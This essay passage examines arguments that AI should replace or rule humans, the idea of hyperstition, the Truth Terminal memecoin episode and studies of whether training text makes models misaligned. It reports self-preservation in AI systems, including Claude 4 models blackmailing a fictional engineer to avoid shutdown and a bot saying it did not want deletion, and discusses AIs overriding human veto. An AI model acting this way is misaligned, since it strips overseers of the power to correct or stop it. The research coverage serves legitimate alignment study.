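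Shiller borrows part of his case from the ethicist Julian Savulescu, who argued that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. Shiller sees no moral difference between choosing among embryos this way and choosing between a human and a machine. But parents who select an embryo still have a child of their own, and hardly anyone blames a couple for having a baby when the same money would have given another family's child a better life.

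In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), the moral philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a similar case, in which aliens wiser and more benevolent than people conclude that the universe would be better without humans. He thought the question left for a human who hears their argument is which side to be on, and that people can side with humanity without believing it has any special importance to the universe. Conscious machines could use the same reasoning to favour their own kind. That would entitle them to look after themselves, but not to take the Earth from its inhabitants, just as parents' love for their children does not entitle them to take a neighbour's house.

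Another defence, which doesn't depend on belonging to a species, draws on the political philosopher G. A. Cohen. He argued that someone who values a particular thing has a reason to keep it even when something better could replace it. People don't replace a friend when they meet someone funnier, for example. Torres quotes Samuel Scheffler making a related point, that valuing something partly means wanting it to last, so the end of humanity would be a loss to anyone who values singing, jokes or friendship. Shiller says it is hard to see what humans have that artificial beings could not be given. Cohen would reply that even a perfect substitute would not be the particular thing we value. This reason for keeping what we value can be outweighed, since people pull down old houses to build better ones, but Shiller's argument leaves it out.

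Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that making artificial beings could give people's lives more meaning, partly by providing a "collective afterlife" of human-like lives that continue after today's people die. If he is right, the last humans might be less lonely and despairing than most people would expect, as Shiller hopes. But people could have this comfort while also having ordinary children.

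### Whether everyone could agree to it

Torres distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, as one might distinguish dying from being dead. Nearly everyone who writes about the subject, including most of those who would prefer a world without people, agrees that going extinct would be terrible if it involved killing or suffering. They disagree about being extinct. Torres is inclined to think that the absence of people would not be bad in itself. Many longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, think the loss of all later generations would be far worse than the deaths. Pro-extinctionists think the absence of people would make the world better.

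A replacement that people freely chose would avoid a nearly universal objection. But Shiller wants humanity to engineer its own extinction while leaving people free to have children, and these aims are hard to combine. Suppose that 99% of the world's eight billion people stop having children while the other 1% have three per couple. Those 80 million people would increase by half each generation and reach eight billion after about eleven generations, or some 340 years. Many of their children would probably adopt the majority's way of life, which would slow the growth. Even so, a group will not die out if, on average, slightly more than two children per couple stay in it.

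Voluntary replacement would require almost every family to agree, generation after generation, and a plan with a deadline would require force. A majority vote could not give consent on behalf of those who refused, just as most of a family cannot consent to an operation on a member who refuses it.

### Metzinger's benevolent machine

An artificial intelligence might want humanity to end for humanity's own sake. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that wishes people well, respects their values and reasons about ethics better than they do. It arrives in four steps at antinatalism, the view that bringing new people into existence is wrong, or at least regrettable.

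In a thought experiment by Thomas Metzinger, a machine finds that conscious creatures suffer more than they realise, because evolution has made them good at deceiving themselves. People consider it more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a contented person happier, and the machine infers from this that their highest value is reducing suffering. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, the machine concludes that it would be best if no more self-conscious beings came to exist on Earth. People reject this conclusion, and the machine attributes their reaction to what Metzinger calls existence bias, a drive to stay alive in almost any circumstances.

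Metzinger says this is not a prediction and he attaches no probability to it. He wants to show that a machine could threaten human survival without being hostile or misunderstanding its instructions. He also concedes that the claim about suffering might be false, or that people might make it false through meditation, drugs or changes to the brain.

The available evidence does not favour the claim. In surveys, most people say they are fairly happy, and people asked at random moments usually report more pleasant feelings than unpleasant ones. Metzinger's machine would dismiss such answers as products of the bias. It would then need another way to measure how people feel, because if reported contentment counts as evidence of self-deception, no answer could count against the theory.

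Better measurements would not settle the matter anyway. Suppose someone's waking day contains twelve pleasant hours and four unpleasant ones, all equally intense. The day is worth living if a bad hour counts twice as much as a good one, but not if it counts four times as much. No one can tell from a brain scan which weighting is right. Metzinger himself denies that there are moral facts for the machine to discover. In his account, it only tries to make people's existing values consistent, and people could make their values just as consistent by giving less priority to suffering.

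In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Lukas Gloor makes the same kind of objection about programming. Before a machine can work out what is ethical, its makers have to tell it what to look for. If it infers values from people's choices, it will find that they want to live, and it can never classify that desire as a bias. If it instead estimates what better-informed and more consistent versions of those people would want, its makers must decide what counts as better informed and which desires take priority when they conflict. The machine's verdict would depend on these decisions as well as on its intelligence. Gloor also thinks that Metzinger's scenario leaves out people's goals and what gives their lives meaning. For example, a climber can accept cold and fear for the sake of reaching a summit without misjudging how much she will enjoy the climb.

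Gloor asks whether people would want to forbid this conclusion from the start or leave open the chance that they are mistaken. He does not claim that they should always overrule the machine. A reasonable answer is to listen to the machine's argument but give the machine no power to act on it. Most antinatalists would want that restriction too. *Better never to kill?* notes that they generally abhor the suggestion that people should end other creatures' lives to spare them suffering.

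Metzinger's thought experiment offers little support for creating an artificial successor, because he says that a fully rational superintelligence would have no difficulty ending its own existence. He has also argued for years that nobody should risk creating artificial consciousness, because programmers could copy a suffering mind any number of times. Shiller's plan would fill the Earth with the conscious artificial beings that Metzinger opposes creating.

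### Faggella and the worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, has done more than either philosopher to promote replacement as a cause. He says the purpose of advanced AI should be to produce a worthy successor. According to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he requires the successor to surpass all of humanity in capability, intelligence and ability to survive, "and (subsequently) moral value".

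In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel reported in Vox that employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and he compared it to a flame that humanity carries. He thought that if AI could carry the flame further, and have kinds of bliss that people cannot imagine, people should let it. When Brad Carson, a former congressman, said he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella told him that most of the room disagreed.

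The torch metaphor makes replacement look more natural than it is. When a runner hands over a torch, the same flame goes on burning, but nobody's experience passes into a machine in that way. A person's experience stops at death, and whatever the machine feels is new. Creating a conscious AI would not require ending human consciousness. Faggella's argument is therefore a reason to create conscious machines and send them to other stars, but not a reason for them to displace people on Earth.

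The word "subsequently" in his definition also implies that moral value follows from capability, but among people it does not. A hospital does not treat a chess champion ahead of a beginner, and cockroaches gain no moral standing from being hard to kill. Faggella could answer that intelligence makes richer experience possible, which is one reason people care more about a chimpanzee than about a shrimp. That is plausible, but it would mean that moral value depends on the richness and quality of experience, and intelligence is an unreliable sign of both. A brilliant machine might be miserable, or feel nothing. Other abstract measures are no better as guides to moral value. Complexity, for example, has a standard mathematical definition by which the most complex picture a screen can show is random static.

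Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, so there is no cosmic standpoint from which a more valuable species could claim humanity's place. A conscious AI would be someone too, so its life could still have value. But on this view, anyone who ranks AI lives against human ones has to say by whose standards, and Faggella's appeal to "cosmic questions" does not specify them.

The people Samuel met over drinks wanted different things. A biologist hoped to merge humans with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution. He expected only a select group of people to make the transition. A researcher at a major AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. But preserving human writing, as a library does, would do little to make up for everyone's death.

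The astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, sets a clearer condition, which the title of Faggella's podcast interview with him sums up as "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". According to the episode page, Rees would find it more tragic to waste the chance of a far more diverse future than to lose the human species. Consciousness is certainly relevant, but it cannot be a sufficient reason to step aside. Pigs are almost certainly conscious, which is a reason to stop mistreating them but not to let them govern us.

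### Lê and human self-importance

Lê takes his case mostly from Land's campaign against human self-importance, and it does not rest on happiness. In Aeon he stresses that everyone dies and that no human belief or ideal will last for ever. Philosophers can point this out, but an artificial superintelligence would make it hard to ignore, because human intelligence would look limited and accidental beside it. Lê writes that Land finds the prospect of a future without humans "something joyous", in a passage that Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026) reproduces. He explains that Land is committed to knowing reality as it is, not to improving human life, so people can contribute only by getting out of the way.

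Lê is mainly explaining Land in that essay, but he also criticizes the same target himself. In *Artificial Will*, Lê (2024) argues that Bostrom and Negarestani both model artificial intelligence on human abilities, values and ends, and that a real artificial intelligence might want none of what they expect. He may well be right, and safety researchers often say something similar. But the possibility that machines might not share any human purpose is at least as good a reason to be careful with them as to welcome them.

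The attack on self-importance does not justify replacing humans either. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that if nothing people do now will matter in a million years, then nothing about that future matters now, including the fact that their acts will no longer matter. Machines will not last forever, so if impermanence makes human projects worthless, it makes theirs worthless too.

Land also spares one human ideal from his criticism, the wish to know the truth whatever the consequences. Some people hold this value, especially philosophers, but neither understanding nor happiness matters to the universe. Extinction would not cure anyone of narcissism either, because the people who needed the lesson would be dead, and if only unfeeling machines remained, there would be no one who had learned it.

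### Handing over decisions without ending humanity

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes a more moderate proposal, in which AIs make most high-stakes decisions and people go on living. The pseudonymous blogger published it in June 2026 as a personal guest post in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group. Humans might keep the solar system and a large share of resources, while AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. This is a case for delegation rather than replacement, though it would still be machine supremacy because machines would decide most of what happens.

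One argument for replacing humans is that AIs could be kinder than people, know more and decide faster. Every past society has done things that later generations found appalling, and the present one is probably no exception. On this view, wise AI advisers would not be enough, because people often agree with a good moral argument, for instance about eating meat, and then carry on as before. The AIs should also keep questioning their own values, because machines that preserved the morality of the 2020s would preserve its mistakes.

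The author roughly guesses that a future guided by a compromise among reasonable moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future. If humans stay in charge, the author expects that no moral theory will guide the future, and guesses that it would then have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise, or under 1% of the best. The author assumes that most of the value at stake lies in filling distant galaxies with happy digital minds. Someone who does not think there is a duty to create such minds will see a much smaller gap.

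The proposal sets demanding conditions for any handover. There should first be strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other aims. They should also be excellent at philosophy, have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and have done well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company. These conditions address many of the fears about handing power to a machine whose motives nobody understands, and Land's position has no similar conditions.

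The author compares the arrangement to representative democracy, in which voters already leave decisions to others. But voters can dismiss their representatives. The author also argues that handing over power need not disenfranchise anyone, because giving digital minds political rights would be a natural extension of liberalism, and they would soon outnumber humans. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had raised a problem with this in 2021. Because software can copy itself, a digital mind that wanted to win an election could create a million voters overnight. The digital minds that the author fears people will disenfranchise also do not exist yet, so people could avoid that injustice by limiting how many they make.

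Delegation could also lead back to replacement. The essay says that if AIs discover objective moral truths, people ought to follow them. If the AIs came to agree with Shiller, or with Metzinger's machine, only the promise to leave humans the solar system would protect people. The essay suggests making an early handover reversible through a legal process by which humans could take power back. But it also compares a human veto over a superintelligence to an amateur's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. And it says that a full handover means giving AIs control of the legal system, so the AIs would judge whether humans had followed the right procedure for removing them.

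## Hyperstition, or fictions that make themselves real

Shiller argued that machines should replace people. The CCRU thought a story about the future could help bring that future about even if nobody argued for it, and called such a story a hyperstition, from "hyper" and "superstition". *Lemurian Time War*, a CCRU text about the novelist William Burroughs, loosely defines hyperstitions as "fictions that make themselves real" and credits the theory to Kaye, a fictional informant. Land told Carstens (2013), in an interview in *Delphi Carstens Hyperstition Tedx*, that a superstition is merely a false belief, but a hyperstition helps cause what it describes.

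### The CCRU's definition

The CCRU's website listed four characteristics of a hyperstition, which O’Sullivan, in *Accelerationism, Hyperstition and Myth-Science*, reproduces. Each is followed here by a translation.

1. "Element of effective culture that makes itself real." An idea is in circulation and influences what people do, and as a result it comes true.
2. "Fictional quantity functional as a time-traveling device." People act now on a picture of the future, so the future seems to reach back and arrange its own past.
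3. "Coincidence intensifier." People who have the idea in mind notice more events that seem to confirm it, and their own actions produce some of those events.
4. "Call to the Old Ones." The storyteller is not the real author. Something ancient and inhuman, like the Old Ones in Lovecraft's horror stories, is using people to enter the world.

A picture of the future can have effects without anything travelling through time. Land's example is cyberspace, a word William Gibson coined in 1982. Land told Carstens that investment in the fictional idea quickly turned it into a real technology. Gibson did influence engineers, and in the late 1980s the software company Autodesk named a virtual-reality project after cyberspace. But the network that grew into the internet had been running since 1969, and most people got web pages instead of the three-dimensional hallucination in Gibson's novels.

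The translation above also leaves out some of the meaning Land finds in coincidences. He considers them signs of "an alien order of time", and his example is the hidden patterns that appear when the letters of ordinary words stand for numbers. Chance produces many such patterns. Suppose the numbers in each word are added up, and the totals for different words are spread evenly over 200 values. Twenty words make 190 pairs, so about one pair should have the same total. A hundred words should give about 25 matching pairs.

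The Old Ones are the part of hyperstition that matters most to the case for machine supremacy. O'Sullivan identifies the inhuman being behind *Meltdown* as capitalism itself. Williams, who wanted hyperstition for the left, kept the feedback but dropped the Old Ones. O'Sullivan suspects that the left avoids such myths because they so often serve reactionaries. Without the Old Ones, a story about machine supremacy can come true only if enough people act on it, and they could decide not to. Land needs something like the Old Ones to make the outcome look settled, but he gives no evidence for them beyond the coincidences.

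A hyperstition doesn't require anyone to believe it. In the CCRU's *Writings 1997-2003* (2015), the group tells a French interviewer that a universe, a religion and a hoax do not differ in principle, and that all are "ultimately unworthy of belief". The later Hyperstition website, which O'Sullivan also quotes, listed "unbelief" as one of hyperstition's three elements, alongside an occult number system and the practice of crediting ideas to invented people. This is a real insight about markets, where a trader may buy something she considers worthless because she expects others to want it. But the CCRU takes it too far, because the sun would not disappear if people stopped acting on it, as a hoax would. Land was more careful with Carstens. He denied that the result is a mere social construction, and said that hyperstition turns lies into truths only under "favorable" circumstances, whose nature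 "requires further investigation".

### Prophecies, models and hype

Sociologists already knew much of this. In 1948 Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. White trade unionists in America, for example, kept black workers out of their unions because they regarded them as strikebreakers. Some of the excluded workers then took jobs during strikes because few others were open to them, and the unionists felt vindicated. The unionists sincerely believed what they said, and Merton saw the pattern as a mistake that better institutions could prevent. Land defines hyperstition as the "experimental (techno-)science of self-fulfilling prophecies". The CCRU mainly adds the wish to produce such prophecies on purpose, starting from stories that their writers know are invented.

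The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how traders' use of a formula helped make it accurate. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for pricing options, which are rights to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. Prices on the new options exchange in Chicago did not fit it well at first. Traders then bought sheets of the formula's prices from Black and used them to spot underpriced or overpriced options, and their trades pushed prices towards the formula. By the mid-1980s the fit was very close. It got worse after the crash of October 1987, when traders started paying more for protection against another crash than the formula implied. Economists and sociologists call a theory's influence on what it describes performativity. Traders could have this influence just by using the formula, even if they didn't believe it or tell a story about the future.

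Ordinary hype aims to attract attention or money, and can succeed even if what it promises never arrives. The blood-testing company Theranos raised more than $700 million by claiming that it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood, but investors' belief in the technology did not make it work. The CCRU blurred the distinction between hype and hyperstition. It wrote on its website, in a passage Carstens quotes, that hype "actually makes things happen and uses belief as a positive power". The group was writing during the dot-com boom, which it called "Cyber-hype". American technology shares lost more than three quarters of their value between March 2000 and October 2002, though the boom did leave behind a great deal of fibre-optic cable that was useful to later companies.

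### A threshold model

A small model can begin the investigation that Land said was needed. Suppose people are deciding whether to believe in a project, and in each round everyone asks three others at random and adopts the majority view. If a share p of people believe, the chance that all three are believers is p³, and the chance that exactly two are is 3p²(1 − p). Together these give the share who believe in the next round:

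new share = 3p² − 2p³

In the last column of the table, one believer in ten gives up after each round, perhaps because the project has disappointed them.

| Round | Starting at 60% | Starting at 40% | Starting at 60%, with one in ten giving up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 65% | 35% | 58% |
| 2 | 72% | 28% | 56% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 53% |
| 4 | 90% | 10% | 49% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 44% |
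| 6 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 37% |

Some fictions seem to have enormous power and most have none because belief has to cross a threshold, which is 50% in the simple version. A story that persuades an extra 2% of people changes the outcome if it moves belief from 49% to 51%, but a rise from 20% to 22% makes no lasting difference.

A fiction is less likely to make itself real when disappointed believers give up on it. If one believer in ten gives up each round, the belief survives only if more than two thirds of the group hold it at the start, and it then levels off at five sixths. If more than one in nine give up, it dies out from any starting point. A false idea therefore does best where people can't easily check it. Real people don't consult strangers at random, though, and a famous investor with a large audience can move a group past its threshold alone.

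The equation describes only belief, and belief helps only where it can affect the outcome. A new ferry service may survive if enough people expect it to last and move to the island, but people's expectations don't affect whether or when an eclipse happens.

### A bank, a currency, a basilisk and two dates

Merton's best-known example, a bank run, fits the model well. Suppose a sound bank keeps a tenth of its deposits in cash and has lent out the rest. If a rumour that it is failing makes customers withdraw more than a tenth, the bank has to sell its loans quickly, probably at a loss, and the rumour comes true. At Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. The bank had made large losses on bonds, so their fear had some basis, but the run caused its collapse. Most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance. Customers whose deposits are fully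 insured have little reason to run, which makes a rumour much less dangerous. American bank failures fell from about 4,000 in 1933 to fewer than a hundred in 1934, when federal insurance began, though officials had by then also shut many weak banks.

Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, expected something similar in 2009. He suggested getting some in case it caught on, and wrote, "If enough people think the same way, that becomes a self fulfilling prophecy." In May 2010 a programmer paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas, and in December 2024 a single bitcoin passed $100,000. A bitcoin pays no interest or dividend, so its price depends almost entirely on what people expect others to pay. Even so, belief was not enough by itself, because the software also had to stop people from spending the same coin twice. Nakamoto had also presented bitcoin as electronic cash, but very few people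 use it to buy groceries, and the belief that it would replace ordinary money has not come true.

Roko's basilisk is often called a hyperstition, for instance in the LessWrong post *lemurian time war by ccru*. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it. The prospect of punishment would give them a reason to help now. People who had never heard of the idea would be safe, because the threat could not have influenced them, so reading about it was supposed to be dangerous. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for about five years, which made the idea famous.

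One weakness of the threat is that, once the machine existed, punishing people would not change what they had already done. Roko would reply that some agents keep to a policy because others could have predicted it. But people today cannot predict a superintelligence's policies in any detail, and if they ignore threats of this kind, a policy of punishing them gains the machine nothing. The basilisk does have the structure of a hyperstition, since it could work only if enough people gave in to it, but there is little sign that they have. Companies build AI for profit, prestige and curiosity, and would have done so without the basilisk.

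Other prophecies fail because believing them cannot bring about what they predict. William Miller, a farmer in New York State, concluded from the Bible that Christ would soon return, and his followers settled on 22 October 1844. Tens of thousands believed it, and some left their crops in the fields, but Christ did not appear. Some of the disappointed believers later founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which has over 20 million members, so the prophecy did help to create something lasting, though not what Miller had predicted.

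Belief in a prediction can also stop it from coming true. The CCRU expected a "calendar crash" at the end of the millennium, when computers that stored years as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Countries that had done much less also had few problems, so the danger was probably exaggerated as well. Still, the warnings led people to make repairs, and predictions of machine supremacy might likewise lead people to prevent it, even when the predictions are meant to bring it about.

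### Truth Terminal

In 2024 an AI system became part of a case much like the ones the CCRU had imagined. In March, Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, set up a website called Infinite Backrooms, where two copies of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus talked to each other without supervision. Ayrey had steered one towards consciousness and self-awareness, while the other pretended to be a computer. According to *Slop World* (Dodge, 2025), the site collected some 9,000 conversations, and Ayrey said that about a third drifted towards ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. In one, the models invented a religion based on "goatse", an obscene shock image from the early web. In April Ayrey wrote a mock research paper about this religion, with Claude as co-author.

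Ayrey then tried to build a copy of himself by training an open model, Llama, on his own conversations with Claude. A mistake in his code filled the training data with things he had said that made Claude refuse. The bot was crude, funny and preoccupied with goatse, and it wrote that it did not want to be deleted. He called it Truth Terminal and gave it an account on X in June.

The investor Marc Andreessen, who had published a manifesto for technological optimism the year before, began chatting with the bot in public, and it asked him for money. Squiffs' *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* quotes its requests, including $10,000 to $15,000 for "ai tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 in case it got "locked up". The bot also suggested launching a token that only people who had spent time talking to it could buy, and some users started posting at it, hoping to qualify.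 On 9 July Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* points out that Andreessen knew he was giving the money to Ayrey, who controlled the bot and could shut it down at any time.

The bot kept posting about a coming "Goatseus Maximus". On 10 October somebody used Pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a cryptocurrency, to launch a token with that name and the symbol GOAT. CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* identifies the creator only by a username. The token was a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke, and gave its owners no claim on anything. Traders who had bought it urged the bot to talk about it, and the bot endorsed it. Ayrey complained that all the model's likely replies had become "coin shilling". The Information reports that he had not prompted the bot to promote the coin, though traders may have.

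GOAT's market value rose from about $4,000 at launch to over $500 million in ten days. (Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, so it was much more than buyers had paid.) CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus* lists a peak price of $1.36 on 17 November, which valued the billion tokens at nearly $1.4 billion. According to IQ.wiki, Ayrey disclosed in October that he held 1.25 million tokens, which would have been worth about $1.7 million at the peak. He said it would be wrong for him to trade on what he knew about how the bot worked.

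The model wrote the bot's posts, but Ayrey approved them before they went out, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*. Blockworks also guesses that he nudged the bot towards Andreessen. Ayrey told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that he picks among continuations of the bot's text and follows the most novel ones. He was unsure what counted as the agent, since the model had persuaded him to act on its behalf "through the sheer force of its humor", but its ideas had also led other people to create coins and promote them.

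The AI systems supplied the religion, the name of the coin, the requests for money and the wording of the endorsements. GOAT would not have existed without those texts. People did everything else. Ayrey built the bot and selected its words, Andreessen gave it money and an audience, a stranger made the coin, and traders bought it and coaxed the bot into advertising it. The price didn't require an AI either, since Dogecoin, which began in 2013 as a joke about a dog, has been worth far more than GOAT.

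A false story about these events best fits the CCRU's definition. Posts on X claimed that Andreessen had funded an autonomous AI that then launched its own coin. The Daily Dot traces the story's spread to a post that treated the bot as worth $150 million when the project's wallet held less than $500,000. Blockworks noted that the story gave people a reason to choose GOAT over millions of similar coins. Their buying raised the value of the tokens that fans had given to the bot, and headlines soon called it the first AI millionaire. The claim about the bot's wealth thus became roughly true, at least on paper, although the bot had still relied on human help.

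The success also brought Ayrey trouble. Scammers and fans created thousands of coins in the bot's honour, sent it tokens and pestered it for endorsements. One of these coins, Fartcoin, reached a total value of $2.4 billion in January 2025. A hacker got into Ayrey's accounts, and Ayrey eventually added a filter to keep the bot away from most talk of cryptocurrency. That January he also set up a foundation through which human custodians can sign contracts for the bot. His research group, Upward Spiral, wants to train other models on hopeful stories. He told Agnew that people should fill future training data with texts that "hyperstition the best version of the future". Researchers have begun to test this idea on language models.

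By 12 August 2026, GOAT had fallen about 99% from its peak, and the whole supply was worth $13.77 million, according to Delta's *Goatseus Maximus*. If Ayrey still had his 1.25 million tokens, they would have been worth around $17,000. Meanwhile, software that trades for people has become an ordinary product. In June 2026, the exchange Coinbase began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts, according to Torpey's *Coinbase Says Let the AI Agents Trade Fartcoin* (2026). These agents can buy and sell within limits that the customer sets in advance, whereas Ayrey approved the bot's posts one at a time.

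### Explanation or new name

A story is easy to call a hyperstition once it has come true. A hyperstition makes itself real by definition, so a story that fails was never one and can't count against the theory. The CCRU made this problem worse by refusing to set a deadline. In the passage on hype that Carstens quotes, the group says that something unreal now may become real later, and will then in a sense always have been real. A believer in Miller's prophecy could defend it with the same argument.

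Looking only at successes like GOAT is misleading. Thousands of people launched coins on Pump.fun that autumn, many of them about the same bot, and nearly all of those coins quickly became worthless. Calling GOAT a hyperstition does not explain why it rose and the others did not. The endorsement, Andreessen's audience and the story about an autonomous AI explain some of the difference, and the rest may have been luck.

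Some writers use "hyperstition" for an artistic or political practice rather than a scientific theory. O'Sullivan places it largely in art and uses it to describe how Land wrote his 1990s essays as messages from the future they predicted. Williams used it for the political task of composing visions of life after capitalism attractive enough that people would work towards them. Nobody can refute a way of writing or a campaign plan, though either can fail to have any effect. But Land makes a causal claim when he tells Carstens that ideas bring about their own reality and that capitalism does this more intensely than anything before it. Supporting that claim requires evidence about ideas that failed to become real as well as those that succeeded.

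Researchers can get such evidence by planting a false belief and observing its effects. The sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts did this in 2008 with an online music market, where over 12,000 people could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. After a while, they inverted the popularity chart for some participants, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Most songs then moved toward their false ranking, so the ranking partly came true. But the very best songs recovered, and people who saw the false chart downloaded less music overall. Merton's theory predicts the first result, and the quality of the songs helps explain the second. No one could have used the concept of hyperstition to predict which songs would recover.

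## Whether stories about AI change how AI behaves

Companies train language models on human writing, including novels about murderous computers and research papers on how an AI might deceive its makers. If models learn from these texts how an AI is likely to behave, stories about hostile AI could help produce hostile AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A model is misaligned when it acts against the intentions of its developers or users. This would be a hyperstition that works without investors or crowds acting on it. It is also easier to test than most hyperstitions, because researchers can train copies of one model on different texts and compare how they behave.

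In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant with example conversations and rewards for good answers. Synthetic documents are texts that another AI writes for an experiment, such as invented news articles. Researchers usually add them during pretraining or during midtraining, a stage between the other two.

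There were early hints that stories about AI do change how AI behaves. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports that Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI during training, probably because it had read published transcripts of an earlier Anthropic experiment. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, noticed that AI misbehaviour closely resembles what people had predicted online. He told Transformer that the predictions may have been correct, that researchers may find only what they look for, or that the predictions may have caused the behaviour. He still called the problem "pretty hypothetical".

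### Four models with different reading

Researchers can separate Turner's explanations by varying the training text and keeping everything else the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models on about 550 billion tokens each. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far fewer than the best commercial models. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove writing about AI and about sinister non-human characters such as HAL 9000, which made up about 9% of the text. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents about AIs facing a high-stakes choice. The AIs did the wrong thing in one model's documents and the right thing in the other's.

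The researchers then asked 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the 2,671 questions that came from articles about AI safety. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents about them.

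| Training text | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, held-out questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI texts filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment texts added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment texts added | 9% | 6% |

The gap between the first two rows is the best evidence that existing writing about AI makes models behave worse. The filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, friendly or not, so the gap does not show that frightening stories are to blame. Adding misalignment texts had a small effect on the article questions and none on the held-out ones. Random guessing would give 50%, so even the model trained on the misalignment texts had no clear preference for misbehaviour. The alignment texts had a much larger effect, which extended to scenarios they had not covered.

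Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, with about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model gave misaligned answers 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on added alignment texts. But the model trained on extra misalignment texts now did better than the unfiltered one, which counts against the idea that models simply take on the behaviour described in their training texts. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned a bad behaviour well is easier to train out of it. The harm did last through post-training in some versions that were given the misalignment texts only late in training.

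The researchers could not afford to repeat each pretraining run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The questions also measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would choose, which may differ from what the model would do with access to real tools.

Fiction worked less well than the main set of documents. One variation trained the models on 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. A team called Hyperstition supplied hundreds of thousands of hopeful stories for parts of the research. The stories may have done worse because they are mostly plot and scenery, or because they resembled the test questions less than the main documents did.

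### The same documents in a larger model

In March 2026, Tomek Korbak and colleagues tested the documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes three copies of the model. The researchers trained one on 230,000 of Tice's alignment documents, one on as many misalignment documents, and one on neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety training.

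On Tice's questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together. In chat tests, both copies trained on extra documents did at least as well as the third. The alignment copy was less prone to blackmail, but the misalignment copy did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. In tests where the models acted as agents, such as impossible coding tasks that check whether they cheat, the three copies did about equally well on average.

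OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make alignment more noticeable to a model, so that later training improves its behaviour faster. That would also explain why Tice's misalignment model improved so much. This is only a hypothesis, and 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few to have a lasting effect. Still, these results make it hard to predict a model's behaviour from whether the AIs in its training documents were good or bad.

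### Blackmail and science fiction

Anthropic has made the strongest public claim that fiction affected a real product. In a 2025 test, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company attributed this primarily to internet text portraying AI as "evil and interested in self-preservation".

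In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a more qualified technical account. They blame Claude's misbehavior in a test mainly on a gap in post-training. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, but the test had it acting by itself with tools. They think Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in such stories. As evidence, they found in a related test that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

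The researchers then trained models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. A large set of these texts cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. About 12,000 of the stories showed characters setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through further training that rewarded harmless behaviour.

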